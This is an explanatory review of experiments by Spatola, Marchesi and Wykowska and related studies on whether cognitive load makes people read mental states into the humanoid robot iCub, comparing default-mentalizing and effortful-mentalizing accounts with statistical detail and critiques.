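# Does Cognitive Load Make People Read Minds into Robots? The Experiments of Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska

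## The question and the tools used to test it

People often explain a robot's behavior in the words they use for other people. For example, someone who sees a robot reach for a ball might think it wants the ball. Psychologists call this mentalizing, which means attributing mental states to an agent to make sense of what it does. They disagree about how much mental effort it takes. Mentalizing may be an almost effortless first response, so that people need effort to see only motors and sensors. Or mentalizing may itself take effort, in which case people should do it less readily when they are occupied with something else.

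In *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) argued that when people interpret a robot's behaviour, they think first about what the robot wants. They ran four online experiments in which people looked at a series of pictures of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and chose between two descriptions of what it was doing.

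The research comes from the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Genoa, where Agnieszka Wykowska leads the unit "Social Cognition in Human-Robot Interaction", according to her IIT profile. Serena Marchesi did her research on iCub in the same unit, and Nicolas Spatola was the 2022 paper's first author. A European Research Council grant of about €1.5 million funded the unit's work on this subject from 2017 to 2022. The general question, according to IIT's project description, *Intentional stance for social attunement*, is whether people take towards robots a mindset they typically take towards other humans, and if so, when.

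### Dennett's three stances

The phrase "intentional stance" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do.

The physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Someone who looks at a branch and predicts that it will break when the snow comes is taking this stance. The design stance ignores what the thing is made of and relies on what its parts are for, assuming that they work. A typist takes this stance in expecting a bell to ring as the carriage nears the margin. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In Dennett's example, a person playing chess against a computer credits it with information about the board and the goal of checkmate, works out the best move for an opponent with that information and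 goal, and expects the computer to make it.

Dennett's case for the intentional stance is practical. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design, and a physical prediction would have been "a pointless and herculean labor". People could still predict a program's moves by treating it as a player. This doesn't require the program to really have beliefs, and Dennett adds that a person can switch stances at will, taking the intentional stance as the computer's opponent and the physical stance as its repairman. So a person who says that iCub wanted the ball may find it a convenient way to talk and have no opinion about whether iCub has desires.

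Dennett's argument is about which strategy predicts well. It leaves open which one comes to mind first, and it does not show that the intentional stance is mentally effortless. His chess player avoids an impossible calculation about circuits, but she still has to think hard to work out the best move.

The psychological claim also depends on research on the brain. Spatola and colleagues follow a theory that people have two systems for understanding events, one social and one physical. The brain regions of the social system overlap with a network that is active when a person has no particular task. Some researchers infer from this overlap that social thinking is the mind's resting state, and that people therefore use mental explanations unless something stops them.

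### What "default" means

Words like "default" and "automatic" can run together three claims about mentalizing that need separate evidence.

One claim is that mentalizing is fast, meaning that people reach the mental explanation sooner than the mechanical one. Another is that it needs few resources, meaning that it uses little working memory, the limited system that holds and processes information for a short time. A process can be fast and still use working memory. For example, a practised cashier adds two prices in a second, but may lose track of the sum if she also has to remember a phone number.

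The remaining claim is that people cannot control mentalizing, so a person who sees the robot reach cannot help thinking that it wants something. This does not follow from mentalizing being fast or taking little effort, since a process can be both and still be controllable, just as people can hold their breath even though breathing takes no thought.

Spatola and colleagues argue that mentalizing is fast and takes little effort, but that people have some control over it. In their view, an observer can't stop the mental explanation from coming first but can decide whether to keep it. Since a robot is not a person, an observer with spare cognitive resources can inhibit that first reading and switch to a mechanical one, which takes effort. A default, in their sense, is the interpretation that comes first and fastest and that a person can still override.

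The mental explanation could be people's default even if they gave mechanical explanations of robots most of the time, provided they had to override the default each time. Counting answers therefore can't settle the question, so Spatola and colleagues framed their hypothesis around how quickly people choose a description and treated how often they choose it as secondary.

### The scenario questionnaire

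The pictures and descriptions come from a questionnaire of 34 short scenarios that Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues built for an earlier study, *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019). Each scenario is a sequence of three photographs showing iCub grasping, pointing, gazing or moving its head. In 20 of them iCub is alone, and in most of the others it is with one or two people. The researchers kept the robot's facial expression the same throughout, so that a smile would not lead anyone to a mental explanation.

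Two sentences appear below the photographs, one at each end of a slider. The mentalistic description explains the action by a mental state, while the mechanistic description explains it without one, as in Dennett's design stance. (This line of research contrasts only the intentional and design stances and leaves out the physical stance.) The slider starts in the middle, and the participant moves it towards the more plausible sentence. A score of 0 is wholly mechanistic and 100 is wholly mentalistic.

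In the scenario that Spatola and colleagues use as their example, photographs show a girl pointing to a ball and the robot taking it and handing it over. The sentence at the mentalistic end of the slider is "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball", and the sentence at the mechanistic end is "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements".

In this item, the mentalistic sentence attributes a desire for the ball to the girl and an understanding of that desire to iCub. Granting iCub a mental state about someone else's mental state is arguably a bigger concession than granting it a simple desire for a ball. The two sentences also differ in how much they explain. "Understood that the girl wants the ball" gives a reason for the whole sequence, including the handing over, while "Tracked the girl's hand movements" explains only how iCub picked up the cue. A participant might prefer the mentalistic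 sentence, or choose it faster, because it summarizes the three photographs better.

The mechanistic sentence is also open to doubt. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, points out that tracking a movement can mean having an internal representation that changes with the movement. That comes close to having a mental state with content. If he is right, someone who picks "tracked" may still be attributing a mental state to the robot.

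Marchesi and colleagues had some warning of this before they collected data. They had asked 14 people with philosophy degrees to rate the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), without the pictures and with "Agent A" in place of the robot's name. The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, as intended, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, not far below the middle of the scale. The researchers then rewrote 15 of their 35 original pairs, and nearly all the problematic sentences were mechanistic. It seems harder to describe a humanoid robot's behaviour in purely mechanical terms than in mental ones, at least in a single natural sentence.

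Datteri's broader complaint is that the questionnaire measures only half of the intentional stance, the attribution of mental states. Dennett's stance also includes the assumption that the agent acts rationally on its beliefs and desires, and no item in the questionnaire addresses that. A participant could think that iCub likes round objects and have no view about whether it will do anything sensible as a result. Measuring the attribution of mental states is enough for the dispute about cognitive load, since both sides are arguing about mental states. Datteri also points out that picking a sentence does not show that a person believes it, and this objection is harder to set aside.

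### What people answered in 2019

Marchesi and colleagues collected answers online from 106 native Italian speakers aged 18 to 72. The average score was 40.73, somewhat on the mechanistic side. Average scores for individual scenarios ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, and only nine of the 34 were above the midpoint.

The main statistical test compared the overall average with 0, the score of someone who gave the fully mechanistic answer every time. The average was far above 0. That standard is easy to meet, but the authors aimed only to show that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards a robot.

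Although the average was about 41, individual answers among the 89 people who had no familiarity with robots clustered towards the two ends of the slider, which means people mostly took a side on each scenario. Based on their personal averages, 62 of the 89 (69.7%) leaned mechanistic and 27 (30.3%) leaned mentalistic.

Answers also seem to have depended on whether the photographs showed people. The 13 scenarios that Marchesi and colleagues list as containing at least one person average about 50, and the other 21 average about 35, although their analysis of hidden dimensions behind the answers led them to conclude that the presence of people was not one. A later revision of the questionnaire supports the difference. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the 34 items to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that formed the most coherent set. These fell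 into two groups, one showing iCub among people and the other showing it alone. The average was 50.78 for the social scenes and 30.62 for the solitary ones, and a second sample of 135 people produced nearly the same gap.

So the lean towards mechanistic answers comes largely from scenes in which the robot is alone. Even in scenes with others, iCub got mentalistic answers only about as much as mechanistic ones. This does not favor the view that people mentalize by default, and in 2019 Marchesi and colleagues themselves speculated that people trying to understand a robot are more prone to the design stance. But the slider records only a person's final answer. Someone who first thought about what the robot understood, then remembered that it was a machine and moved the slider towards the mechanistic answer, could get the same score as someone who saw a machine from the start.

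The scores also cannot show whether people respond to robots differently than to humans or other machines. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human in place of iCub, and participants found it very strange, because sentences about calibrating motors make no sense for a person. A machine without eyes or a face does not work either, because many of the mentalistic sentences describe looking or being surprised. In the 2021 paper, the authors also conceded that a single slider assumes that mentalistic and mechanistic thinking are opposites, which they may not be.

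### How a second task can reveal effort

Psychologists measure how much mental effort a process takes by giving people something else to do at the same time. In a dual-task experiment, participants memorize something, such as a grid of black and white squares, and hold it in mind while they do the task of interest. A memory test then checks whether they remembered it. The grid is simple on some trials and complex on others. A complex grid imposes a higher cognitive load, meaning that it demands more of working memory.

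The reasoning is simple. A process that needs working memory should suffer when the grid is already filling it, and a process that does not should carry on much as before. A slowdown alone proves little, though, since a hard second task may slow everything. The informative quantity is the difference between the two descriptions:

*gap = time to choose the mechanistic description − time to choose the mentalistic description*

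Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that under low load people take 1,600 milliseconds to choose a mechanistic description and 1,500 to choose a mentalistic one, a gap of 100. If high load raises these times to 1,800 and 1,700, the gap is still 100, and there is no sign that either choice depends more on working memory than the other. If the times rise to 2,000 and 1,700, the gap grows to 300 because load slowed the mechanistic choice more. If they rise to 1,800 and 1,950, the gap becomes −150 because load slowed the mentalistic choice more.

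Spatola and colleagues predict that cognitive load widens the gap. On their account, everyone starts with the mentalistic explanation, and load leaves fewer resources for switching to the mechanistic one. Choosing the mechanistic description should then become relatively slow. Choosing the mentalistic one should take about as long as before, and might even become faster if busy people stop weighing the alternative. Load might also lead to more mentalistic choices, since fewer people would complete the switch, but the researchers' hypothesis does not depend on this.

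The opposing view holds that mentalizing draws on working memory. In their 2019 paper, Marchesi and colleagues discuss a version of this view, Bohl and van den Bos's proposal that reasoning about other minds is slow, laborious and often conscious. The main evidence for the view comes from load studies in which people watch other humans act. If it also applies to robots, people under load should choose mentalistic descriptions less often, and the gap should shrink or reverse.

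The timing of the load also matters. Spatola and colleagues divide the task into an early stage, in which a person forms a representation of the scene, and a late stage, in which she uses it to choose between the descriptions. An experimenter can make people hold the grid in mind while they look at the photographs, while they choose, or during both. If people move away from the mental explanation in the early stage, a load that arrives only after the photographs have gone should make little difference. But a grid that is too easy to remember would also make little difference, so such a result needs careful interpretation.

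## The case for a default: four experiments with iCub

Spatola and colleagues expect load to widen the gap because of a theory that people use a social cognition system to understand agents through their beliefs and desires, and a physical cognition system to understand objects through their mechanical properties. On this theory, the effortful move from a mentalistic reading to a mechanistic one is a switch from the social system to the physical one. The theory assumes that everyone starts in the social system, so the researchers care more about when people switch than whether they do, and therefore concentrate on speed.

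The authors accept that their data leave one part of the theory open. The social system might produce a first answer that the physical system later corrects, or both systems might run at the same time and pool their results into a single answer, with no first answer to correct. Slow mechanistic choices are compatible with either arrangement.

### The argument from the resting brain

The idea of two competing systems comes largely from brain imaging. In *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains* (2012), Jack, Dawson and colleagues scanned 45 students while they solved social and mechanical problems. The social problems were stories about people with false beliefs and videos of conversations that often involved misunderstandings. The mechanical problems were written puzzles and filmed physics demonstrations. Social problems raised activity in one network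 of brain regions and pushed activity in another below its resting level, and mechanical problems did the reverse. The pattern was the same for text and video.

If the two kinds of thinking suppress each other, seeing iCub as a machine means suppressing the system people use to see it as an agent, and it is reasonable to suspect that this takes mental effort. The timing in the scanner also resembles the early and late stages that Spatola and colleagues distinguish. The networks suppressed each other while students were taking in the material, but this pattern broke down once they had to answer. Jack and colleagues infer that people have trouble building social and mechanical representations at the same time, but can draw on either kind when they decide.

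Mutual suppression does not imply that people start on the social side. To argue that they do, Spatola and colleagues turn to the default mode network, which is active at rest. Mars, Neubert and colleagues (2012), in *On the relationship between the "default mode network" and the "social brain"*, searched a database of published scans and compared brain activity during rest (485 papers) with activity during social tasks (52 papers). The two maps overlapped in several regions. When the researchers narrowed the search to 24 papers on theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, the overlap shrank to two areas towards the back of the brain.

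Inferring a social default from this overlap is the weakest step, because one brain region can support several kinds of thought. Wen, Mitchell and Duncan (2020), in *The Functional Convergence and Heterogeneity of Social, Episodic, and Self-Referential Thought*, found broadly similar activity across the brain for theory of mind, moral dilemmas, autobiographical memory, spatial navigation, judgments about oneself and others, and rest. By the same reasoning, autobiographical memory and spatial navigation would also be defaults.

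Spunt, Meyer and Lieberman (2015) tested this more directly in *The Default Mode of Human Brain Function Primes the Intentional Stance*. They showed 21 adults photographs of people and asked whether a sentence matched each one. Some sentences described the person's state of mind, and others described a physical feature of the person's behavior. Participants were quicker to judge sentences about the mind correctly when the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, part of the default mode network, was more active in the pause before the photograph. They were not quicker with sentences about physical behavior. Resting activity therefore seems to prepare people to think about minds.

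However, this preparation did not make people faster at mental judgments overall. Correct judgments took 2.02 seconds for sentences about the mind and 1.96 seconds for sentences about the body, a difference that was not statistically significant. The photographs showed humans, whom people should find easiest to interpret in mental terms. Preparation for mental judgments is therefore not enough to show that people make them first, which Spatola and colleagues' theory requires.

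The theory is also in tension with the imaging work behind it. Demanding tasks that don't involve people usually reduce activity in the default mode network, and harder tasks reduce it more. Memorizing a pattern of black and white squares is such a task. Taken at face value, mutual suppression predicts that memorizing a complex grid should suppress the social system and make the mechanistic reading easier, the opposite of what Spatola and colleagues expect.

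Jack and colleagues themselves argue that the network cannot be wholly automatic, since an automatic process would continue regardless of other tasks. They also define "intentional stance" more narrowly than Dennett does, as a detached, deliberate way of reasoning about mental states that recruits brain regions involved in executive control. They propose that the social default is instead a warmer response to what others feel. Choosing the better of two sentences about what iCub understood seems closer to the deliberate kind. The imaging makes an effortful switch plausible, but the claim about its direction has to rest on how people behave.

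### How the experiments differ

All four experiments ran online and used scenarios from the 2019 questionnaire. The researchers calculated that they needed 66 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and each sample was larger than that. Participants were about 21 or 22 years old on average. They said which description fitted the pictures and did not have to reflect on the robot's goals. The researchers see this as an advantage because they suspect that telling people to think about goals bypasses the default process.

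The experiments differ mainly in the order of events within a trial. In the table, "grid test" means the memory check on the grid.

| Experiment | People | Order of events | Load present during | Main result for response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | Scenario with one description → other description → retain or change | No added load | Leaving the mentalistic description was slower than keeping it |
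| 2 | 72 | Grid → scenario → choice → grid test | Scenario and choice | Mentalistic choices 207 ms faster under high load |
| 3 | 72 | Scenario → grid → choice → grid test | Choice only | No significant effect |
| 4 | 72 | Grid → scenario → grid test → choice | Scenario only | Mentalistic choices 403 ms faster under high load |

### Experiment 1: keeping or changing a description

The first experiment had no memory task. It asked whether leaving a mentalistic description takes longer than leaving a mechanistic one.

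Participants saw a scenario with one description for six seconds, and then the other description for five. They pressed one key to keep the first description or another to switch to the second. The mentalistic description came first in half of the 34 trials and the mechanistic one in the other half. If the mentalistic reading is the default, switching away from it should be slow. Switching away from the mechanistic description should be no harder than keeping it, because the switch returns participants to their default.

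That is roughly what happened. When the mentalistic description came first, participants took about 155 milliseconds longer to change than to retain it (p = 0.019). When the mechanistic description came first, the difference was 53 milliseconds and not significant (p = 0.408). The authors tested this contrast with a statistical model that accounts for differences in speed between people and between scenarios. The estimated interaction, meaning how much the extra time for changing depended on which description came first, was B = 177.54 milliseconds (p = 0.034). The 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 342 milliseconds, so the data are compatible with anything from a trivial effect to a large one.

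In a direct comparison of the two kinds of change, participants were about 374 milliseconds slower to go from mentalistic to mechanistic than the other way (p = 0.006).

The proportion of choices did not depend on which description came first (p = 0.799). The asymmetry appeared only in the timing, where the researchers had said they would look for it. They interpreted the slower change as a sign of greater effort, but the experiment did not tax working memory, so it provides direct evidence only about speed.

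### Experiment 2: load throughout

Experiment 2 added the grids. The complex grid was four squares by five, half of them black, and the simple one was four by four. (The paper lists six black and six white squares for the simple grid, which accounts for only 12 of its 16.) In a pretest with 20 people, average recall was about 81% for simple grids and 71% for complex ones. The experiment therefore compared a moderate load with a somewhat heavier one, and had no condition without a memory task.

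In each trial, participants saw a grid for three seconds, then the scenario for five seconds, then both descriptions together. The response keys stayed locked for the first three seconds after the descriptions appeared, to reduce the effect of differences in reading speed and to stop people from picking whichever sentence they read first. Response times were counted from when the keys unlocked. After choosing, participants saw a second grid and said whether it matched the first.

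The authors also dropped nine of the 34 scenarios because their two sentences differed in length by more than 15 characters. Longer sentences take longer to read, and the extra time could have been mistaken for a difference between mental and mechanical thinking.

Under low load, participants chose mentalistic descriptions about 69 milliseconds faster than mechanistic ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.336). Under high load, they chose mentalistic descriptions about 207 milliseconds faster (p = 0.002). The interaction between load and choice was significant (B = 181.18, p = 0.031), so the gap widened, as the theory predicts. The interaction remained significant when the authors kept only the trials on which people had answered the grid test correctly, so the effect is unlikely to have come from people who had given up on the memory task.

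Load did not change what people chose. The proportion of mentalistic choices was practically the same with simple and complex grids (p = 0.879).

Two explanations for the wider gap remained. Mentalistic sentences might be easier to process, so that a busy person gets through them faster. The effect would then arise late, while people were weighing the descriptions, and would have more to do with language than with how they saw the robot. Or the effect might arise early, while people were looking at the photographs. The authors cite evidence that people encode goals more strongly than other details and retrieve them faster. A busy observer might therefore remember mainly what iCub was trying to do, and a mentalistic sentence would match that memory better. The authors add that both explanations could be true.

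### Experiments 3 and 4: moving the load

The last two experiments separated these explanations by changing when participants saw the grid. In Experiment 3, they saw the scenario before the grid, so they had to remember the grid only while reading the descriptions and choosing. If mentalistic sentences are easier to process for people under cognitive load, the gap should have appeared here as well.

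The interaction was not significant, and its sign was the reverse of the one in Experiment 2 (B = −146.74, p = 0.194). Participants were not significantly faster with mentalistic descriptions overall, and load again left their choices unchanged. Keeping only the trials with correct grid answers made no difference. The authors conclude that the results do not support a late effect of load. In their abstract, they go further and treat the absence of an effect as a sign that people can control mentalizing at this stage.

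In Experiment 4, participants instead memorized the grid, looked at the scenario and took the grid test before they saw either description. They no longer had to remember the grid when they chose, so any effect of the grid's complexity must have come from what happened earlier in the trial.

This experiment produced the largest effect of the series. With simple grids, the mentalistic advantage was about 43 milliseconds and not significant (p = 0.568). With complex grids, it was about 403 milliseconds (95% confidence interval 251 to 554, p < 0.001). The interaction was again significant (B = 276.13, p = 0.004), including on trials with correct grid answers (p = 0.014).

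It was also the only experiment in which load affected what people chose. Mentalistic choices were about five percentage points more common after complex grids, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). Such a rise is consistent with the theory, but Experiment 2 showed no sign of it under a longer load.

### Combining speed and choice

The authors ran a second analysis on each experiment, using a score that combines response time with choice. They adapted it from the linear integrated speed-accuracy score, which Vandierendonck (2018), in *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching*, describes as a response time adjusted for errors. A person can be fast by being careless, so the score adds a penalty for mistakes:

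*score = average response time + proportion of errors × (standard deviation of response times ÷ standard deviation of errors)*

The ratio in brackets converts errors into milliseconds, so that a typical difference in errors counts as much as a typical difference in speed.

Participants cannot make errors in the iCub task, because neither description is the correct one. Spatola and colleagues instead used the proportion of times a participant chose one description over the other. They describe the result as the time to choose the mentalistic description, weighted by the proportion of mentalistic and mechanistic choices.

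The score agreed with the response times in the first three experiments. In Experiment 1, changing to the mentalistic description was faster than changing to the mechanistic one (p = 0.027). In Experiment 2, participants chose the mentalistic description faster under high load than under low load (p = 0.032). This suggests that load sped up mentalistic choices and did not merely slow mechanistic ones, which is a stronger claim than a wider gap between the two would support. Experiment 3 again showed no effect.

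In Experiment 4, the effect on the combined score was not significant, even though the effect on response times was strongest there. The authors suggest that the combined score has less statistical power, or that load has a bigger effect when it covers both the scenario and the choice, as in Experiment 2. They have doubts about the second explanation because load during the choice alone had no effect in Experiment 3. The response times don't support it either, since the advantage under high load was about twice as large in Experiment 4 as in Experiment 2.

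Another possible explanation is the way the score is calculated. If it includes the proportion of mentalistic choices, as the paper's description suggests, then both slower responses and more mentalistic choices raise it. Suppose that load cuts a person's average time for mentalistic choices from 1,500 to 1,400 milliseconds and raises her proportion of such choices from 0.40 to 0.45. With standard deviations of 500 milliseconds for the times and 0.25 for the proportions, her score is 2,300 with or without load, even though both changes fit the theory.

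Vandierendonck warns against combining two measures when a factor affects them in opposite directions. He also notes that when a theory makes predictions only about speed, the other measure is irrelevant to it. Because Spatola and colleagues' hypothesis is about speed, the failure in Experiment 4 is weaker evidence against it than it first appears, and the significant scores in Experiments 1 and 2 add little to the evidence from response times.

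### The authors' conclusion

Spatola and Chaminade (2022) found related results with another robot task in *Cognitive load increases anthropomorphism of humanoid robot. The automatic path of anthropomorphism*. They varied the cognitive load of people watching an active robot and measured anthropomorphism, the broader tendency to attribute human characteristics to it. In two of their three experiments, they also found evidence that switching from social to physical cognition takes mental resources. In the other, they asked observers to focus on what the robot was doing or why, and concluded that focusing explicitly on intentions biases the automatic process. The two papers share a first author and a theory, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

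The authors' best evidence comes from comparing Experiments 3 and 4. Holding a complex grid in mind while watching the robot gave mentalistic descriptions an advantage, even though people had finished with the grid before they read either description. A grid shown after the scene had no detectable effect. The authors take this to mean that load shapes how people initially represent the robot's action.

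They conclude that people understand a robot socially by default, and are less likely to read it mechanically when mental resources are scarce. Cognitive load matters mainly while the observer is still forming a picture of the scene, and less once that picture is stable. In their view, social cognition is a shortcut for explaining the behavior of other systems, and people use it even when the system is not human.

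## The case for effort: load studies of human action

On the opposing view, mentalizing takes effort because observers can't see intentions. They have to infer them from what a person is doing and what that person probably knows, and keep these facts in mind while combining them. Meyer and Lieberman (2012), in *Social Working Memory*, compare this to holding numbers in mind while doing arithmetic. If they are right, cognitive load should make people worse at mentalizing.

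Some mentalizing gets harder as it involves more information. Meyer and Lieberman cite research in which adults made more errors when beliefs were nested more deeply, as in "Bob thinks that John knew that Mary wanted to go to the shop". They also cite experiments in which a second task made people less accurate at judging others' beliefs or character traits. But keeping track of three people's thoughts is much harder than seeing that someone wants a ball, so these results don't show that simple cases take effort.

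Meyer and Lieberman's own imaging work also weakens the argument from the resting brain. They had people in a scanner rank two, three or four of their friends on a personality trait. The more friends people had to rank, the more active both their mentalizing network and the network for ordinary working memory became. So a brain network that is active at rest can also be involved in demanding tasks.

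### Load and the question "why"

Spunt and Lieberman (2013), in *The Busy Social Brain*, looked for signs in brain activity that mentalizing takes effort. Participants memorized an easy phone number, such as 555-5555, or a hard one, such as 813-5467, and then watched videos of a person doing something. They either just watched or tried to work out what the person was doing, how, or why.

The hard numbers had little effect on the mirror neuron system, a set of brain areas that respond both when people perform an action and when they see someone else perform it. With easy numbers, activity in the mentalizing system was associated with the goal of working out why the person was acting, but the hard numbers "extinguished" this association. Spunt and Lieberman concluded that the mirror system identifies behavior automatically, while explaining the behavior by a mental state is a controlled process.

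One of the regions that became less active was the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which also seems to prepare people at rest to think about minds. Even if it does, it may still depend on mental resources that remembering a phone number can use up.

However, Spunt and Lieberman did not record how well participants answered the questions, so people with hard numbers in mind might have understood the actor's reasons just as well, despite the drop in brain activity.

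### Load and performance

In *Is action understanding an automatic process?*, Thompson, Long and colleagues (2022) measured performance directly. Participants read a short phrase, saw a photograph of a hand miming an action, and said whether the phrase described it. Some phrases named the action, such as "to turn", and others named the intention behind it, such as "to open". The researchers matched the two sets of phrases for length, word frequency and abstractness. They used mimed actions because objects can reveal the answer. In an earlier task, for example, people could judge whether someone was trying "to be healthy" by noticing whether the hand was near a salad or a beer.

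They scored performance by dividing average response time by the proportion of correct answers, so higher scores are worse. A person who averages 900 milliseconds and is right 90% of the time scores 1,000.

In the first experiment, 31 people did the task with nothing to memorize. They found intentions slightly harder to recognize than movements, with scores of 900 and 869 respectively, a significant difference (p = 0.033).

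In the second experiment, 34 people did the same task while remembering an easy or a hard seven-digit number. Their average score worsened from 1,188 with easy numbers to 1,257 with hard ones (p = 0.002). The hard numbers impaired judgments of both actions and intentions, with no significant difference in the size of the impairment.

The third experiment replaced the numbers with visual patterns, to tax perceptual resources. The 33 participants did no worse with a pattern of five elements than with a single element. Thompson and colleagues concluded that perceptual load impairs judgments of both actions and intentions, because people who remembered even one element did much worse than people in the first experiment who had nothing to remember. Their scores, where higher is worse, were 1,116 for actions and 1,108 for intentions, compared with 869 and 900 in the first experiment.

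That conclusion is weaker than the one about numbers. It comes from an exploratory comparison between different groups of people, and any second task might slow people down. Thompson and colleagues reply that an earlier study of imitation found no such slowing. But they accept that they cannot tell whether the simple patterns used up perceptual resources or attention in general.

The experiment with numbers is good evidence that identifying an intention takes some working memory. It doesn't show that this takes more working memory than the alternative, since load made it just as hard to recognize that a hand was turning something. Spunt and Lieberman's results suggested that load would impair only answers to the question "why", but it impaired both kinds of answer. Nor did it impair "why" answers less, as we would expect if describing an action by its intention took less effort than describing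 it in other ways.

### Does asking about intentions change the process?

Spatola and colleagues reply to Spunt and Lieberman that instructions to think about goals may bypass the default process. A person might see at once that a man is reaching for a glass because he is thirsty, but reason more laboriously when an experimenter asks her to explain why. If so, load would disrupt the deliberate reasoning, and we would learn little about the spontaneous kind. In support, they cite an imaging study by de Lange and colleagues, in which deliberate reflection on intentions affected how the mirror and mentalizing areas work together.

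The same objection applies to Thompson and colleagues' task. Participants read "to open" before they saw the hand, so they were checking an intention that someone else had suggested. Thompson and colleagues note that an automatic social process should need no instruction, resist conscious control and keep working during a second task, but their experiments addressed only the third criterion.

However, the reply also weakens some of the evidence for a default. If explicit questions bypass the default process, Spunt, Meyer and Lieberman's study of the resting brain is also weak evidence for it, since its participants also answered direct questions about states of mind. The iCub task has less of this problem, but it still shows every participant a sentence about what the robot understood.

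Spatola and Chaminade compared "what" and "why" goals and concluded that the goal can change how load affects anthropomorphism. This supports the reply's claim that instructions matter. But anthropomorphism covers much more than attributing intentions, and a goal can bias a process without bypassing it. To show that Spunt and Lieberman's result depended on their instructions, someone would have to repeat their experiment with people who mentalize without being asked.

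### Do busy people see more intention?

The theory behind the iCub experiments closely resembles one from research on human behavior. In 2008 the psychologist Rosset proposed that people automatically take what others do to be intentional. Slower, controlled thinking can then confirm or override this judgment if the person has enough time and mental capacity. On this model, someone who sees a man knock over a glass first assumes he meant to, and needs a further step to see it as an accident. People who are busy or rushed should therefore judge more behavior to be intentional.

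Rosset found that people were more likely to judge an action deliberate when they had to answer quickly. Begue and colleagues later found the same in people who had been drinking. But Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024) point out in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias* that neither result isolates working memory, because time pressure can make people anxious and alcohol affects many mental functions. Rosset also used written descriptions, whose wording may have suggested that an action was deliberate.

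Eisenkoeck and colleagues therefore used a memory task and videos of a finger on a key. They told participants that in some videos the person was pressing the key and in others a mechanism underneath was pulling the finger down. Participants judged each movement "intentional" or "unintentional". In fact, every trial used the same video, in which the mechanism pulled the finger down. Only the delay before the movement varied, so any difference between groups could not come from what they saw.

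The researchers randomly assigned people to remember nothing, one digit or six digits while they watched and judged actions. They tested 42 people in the laboratory, then repeated the experiment online and analyzed data from 323 people. The table gives the average percentage of trials in which each group judged the action intentional.

| Memory task | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 59.1% |
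| One digit | 64.9% | 60.7% |
| Six digits | 61.9% | 63.4% |

Participants judged the movement intentional on 62.5% of trials in the laboratory and 61.1% online, both significantly more than half, even though it was never intentional. But load made no significant difference in the laboratory (p = 0.892) or online (p = 0.227). Eisenkoeck and colleagues concluded that Rosset's model is incomplete and needs revision. They raise the possibility that the first judgment isn't always "intentional" and depends on the situation and on experience.

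The result also counts against the effort view. If judging a movement intentional took working memory, people remembering six digits should have done it less often, but they did not.

The strength of this evidence against a default depends partly on its precision. The online averages rose with load, as Rosset's model predicts. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the difference between no digits and six digits was about 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 9. The interval excludes a large effect but includes one of about five points, the size of the shift in choices in the fourth iCub experiment. The researchers also chose the online sample size to detect a different effect, a correlation between working memory capacity and judgments of intention.

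Eisenkoeck and colleagues expected people with more capacity to override the first judgment more often. Across the whole online sample, the correlation was weak and not quite significant (r = −0.09, p = 0.057). It was clear only among people who remembered one digit (r = −0.29, p < 0.001). They suggest that capacity might matter most when a task uses some of it but not nearly all. This pattern came from an exploratory analysis and would need to be replicated before it could count as strong evidence.

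The load may also have been too heavy in the laboratory and too light online. In the laboratory, people with six digits answered about 14.7 of the 24 memory questions correctly, not far above the 12 they would get by guessing. Some may have given up on the digits, although looking only at trials with correct memory answers did not change the result. Online, the six-digit group got 21.4 right and the one-digit group 22.0, so six digits may have been barely harder than one. The researchers couldn't check whether people at home were writing the digits down.

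Eisenkoeck and colleagues add two caveats. First, a close-up of a finger removes most of the signs that a person is acting, and those signs may trigger the bias towards intention. They suggest using storyboards or pictures of people doing things, which would be closer to the iCub scenarios. Second, remembering digits isn't a social task, so it may not have taxed the social process people use to judge intentions. A social task, such as keeping track of facts about several friends, might interfere more. The second caveat can't explain why the iCub experiments came out differently, because memorizing a grid of squares isn't social either.

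Finally, Eisenkoeck and colleagues analyzed only which answer people gave, so their experiments do not test Spatola and colleagues' claim about speed.

### When load makes actions seem less intentional

In *The Dual Process model*, Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues (2025) found that load can even reduce judgments of intention. They studied side effects that a person foresees but does not aim for. People usually call them more intentional when harmful than when helpful, a pattern known as the Knobe effect. In one scenario, a farmer's pesticide harms a neighbor's crop, and in its counterpart, his antifungal treatment protects it.

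In the first study, 195 people each read eight scenarios, with either all harmful or all helpful side effects, and rated how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 7. Some had no memory task, while others had to remember either an easy pattern of four dots in a line or a hard pattern of five dots scattered across a grid. For helpful side effects, the average rating was 3.30 without a memory task, 2.11 with the easy pattern and 2.06 with the hard one. Ratings of harmful side effects did not change significantly.

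The second study, with 233 people, added a six-second time limit for people given the memory task. Ratings of helpful side effects again fell, from 2.84 in the comparison group to 1.71 with the easy dot pattern and 1.89 with the hard one. Ratings of harmful side effects rose slightly, from 4.97 to 5.13 and 5.46, but neither rise was significant. Since the comparison group had no time limit, any effect could have come from the memory task, the hurrying or both.

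A model in which "intentional" is always the first answer does not predict that people under cognitive load will rate helpful side effects as less intentional. Zucchelli and colleagues propose that the intuitive answer depends on the outcome. In their account, harm provokes an emotional reaction that makes people quick to see intention, while the quick answer about a benefit is that the person didn't intend it. The researchers suspect that ratings of harm were already too high to rise much further under load. But those ratings could still have fallen, and they should have if load simply made it harder to attribute intentions.

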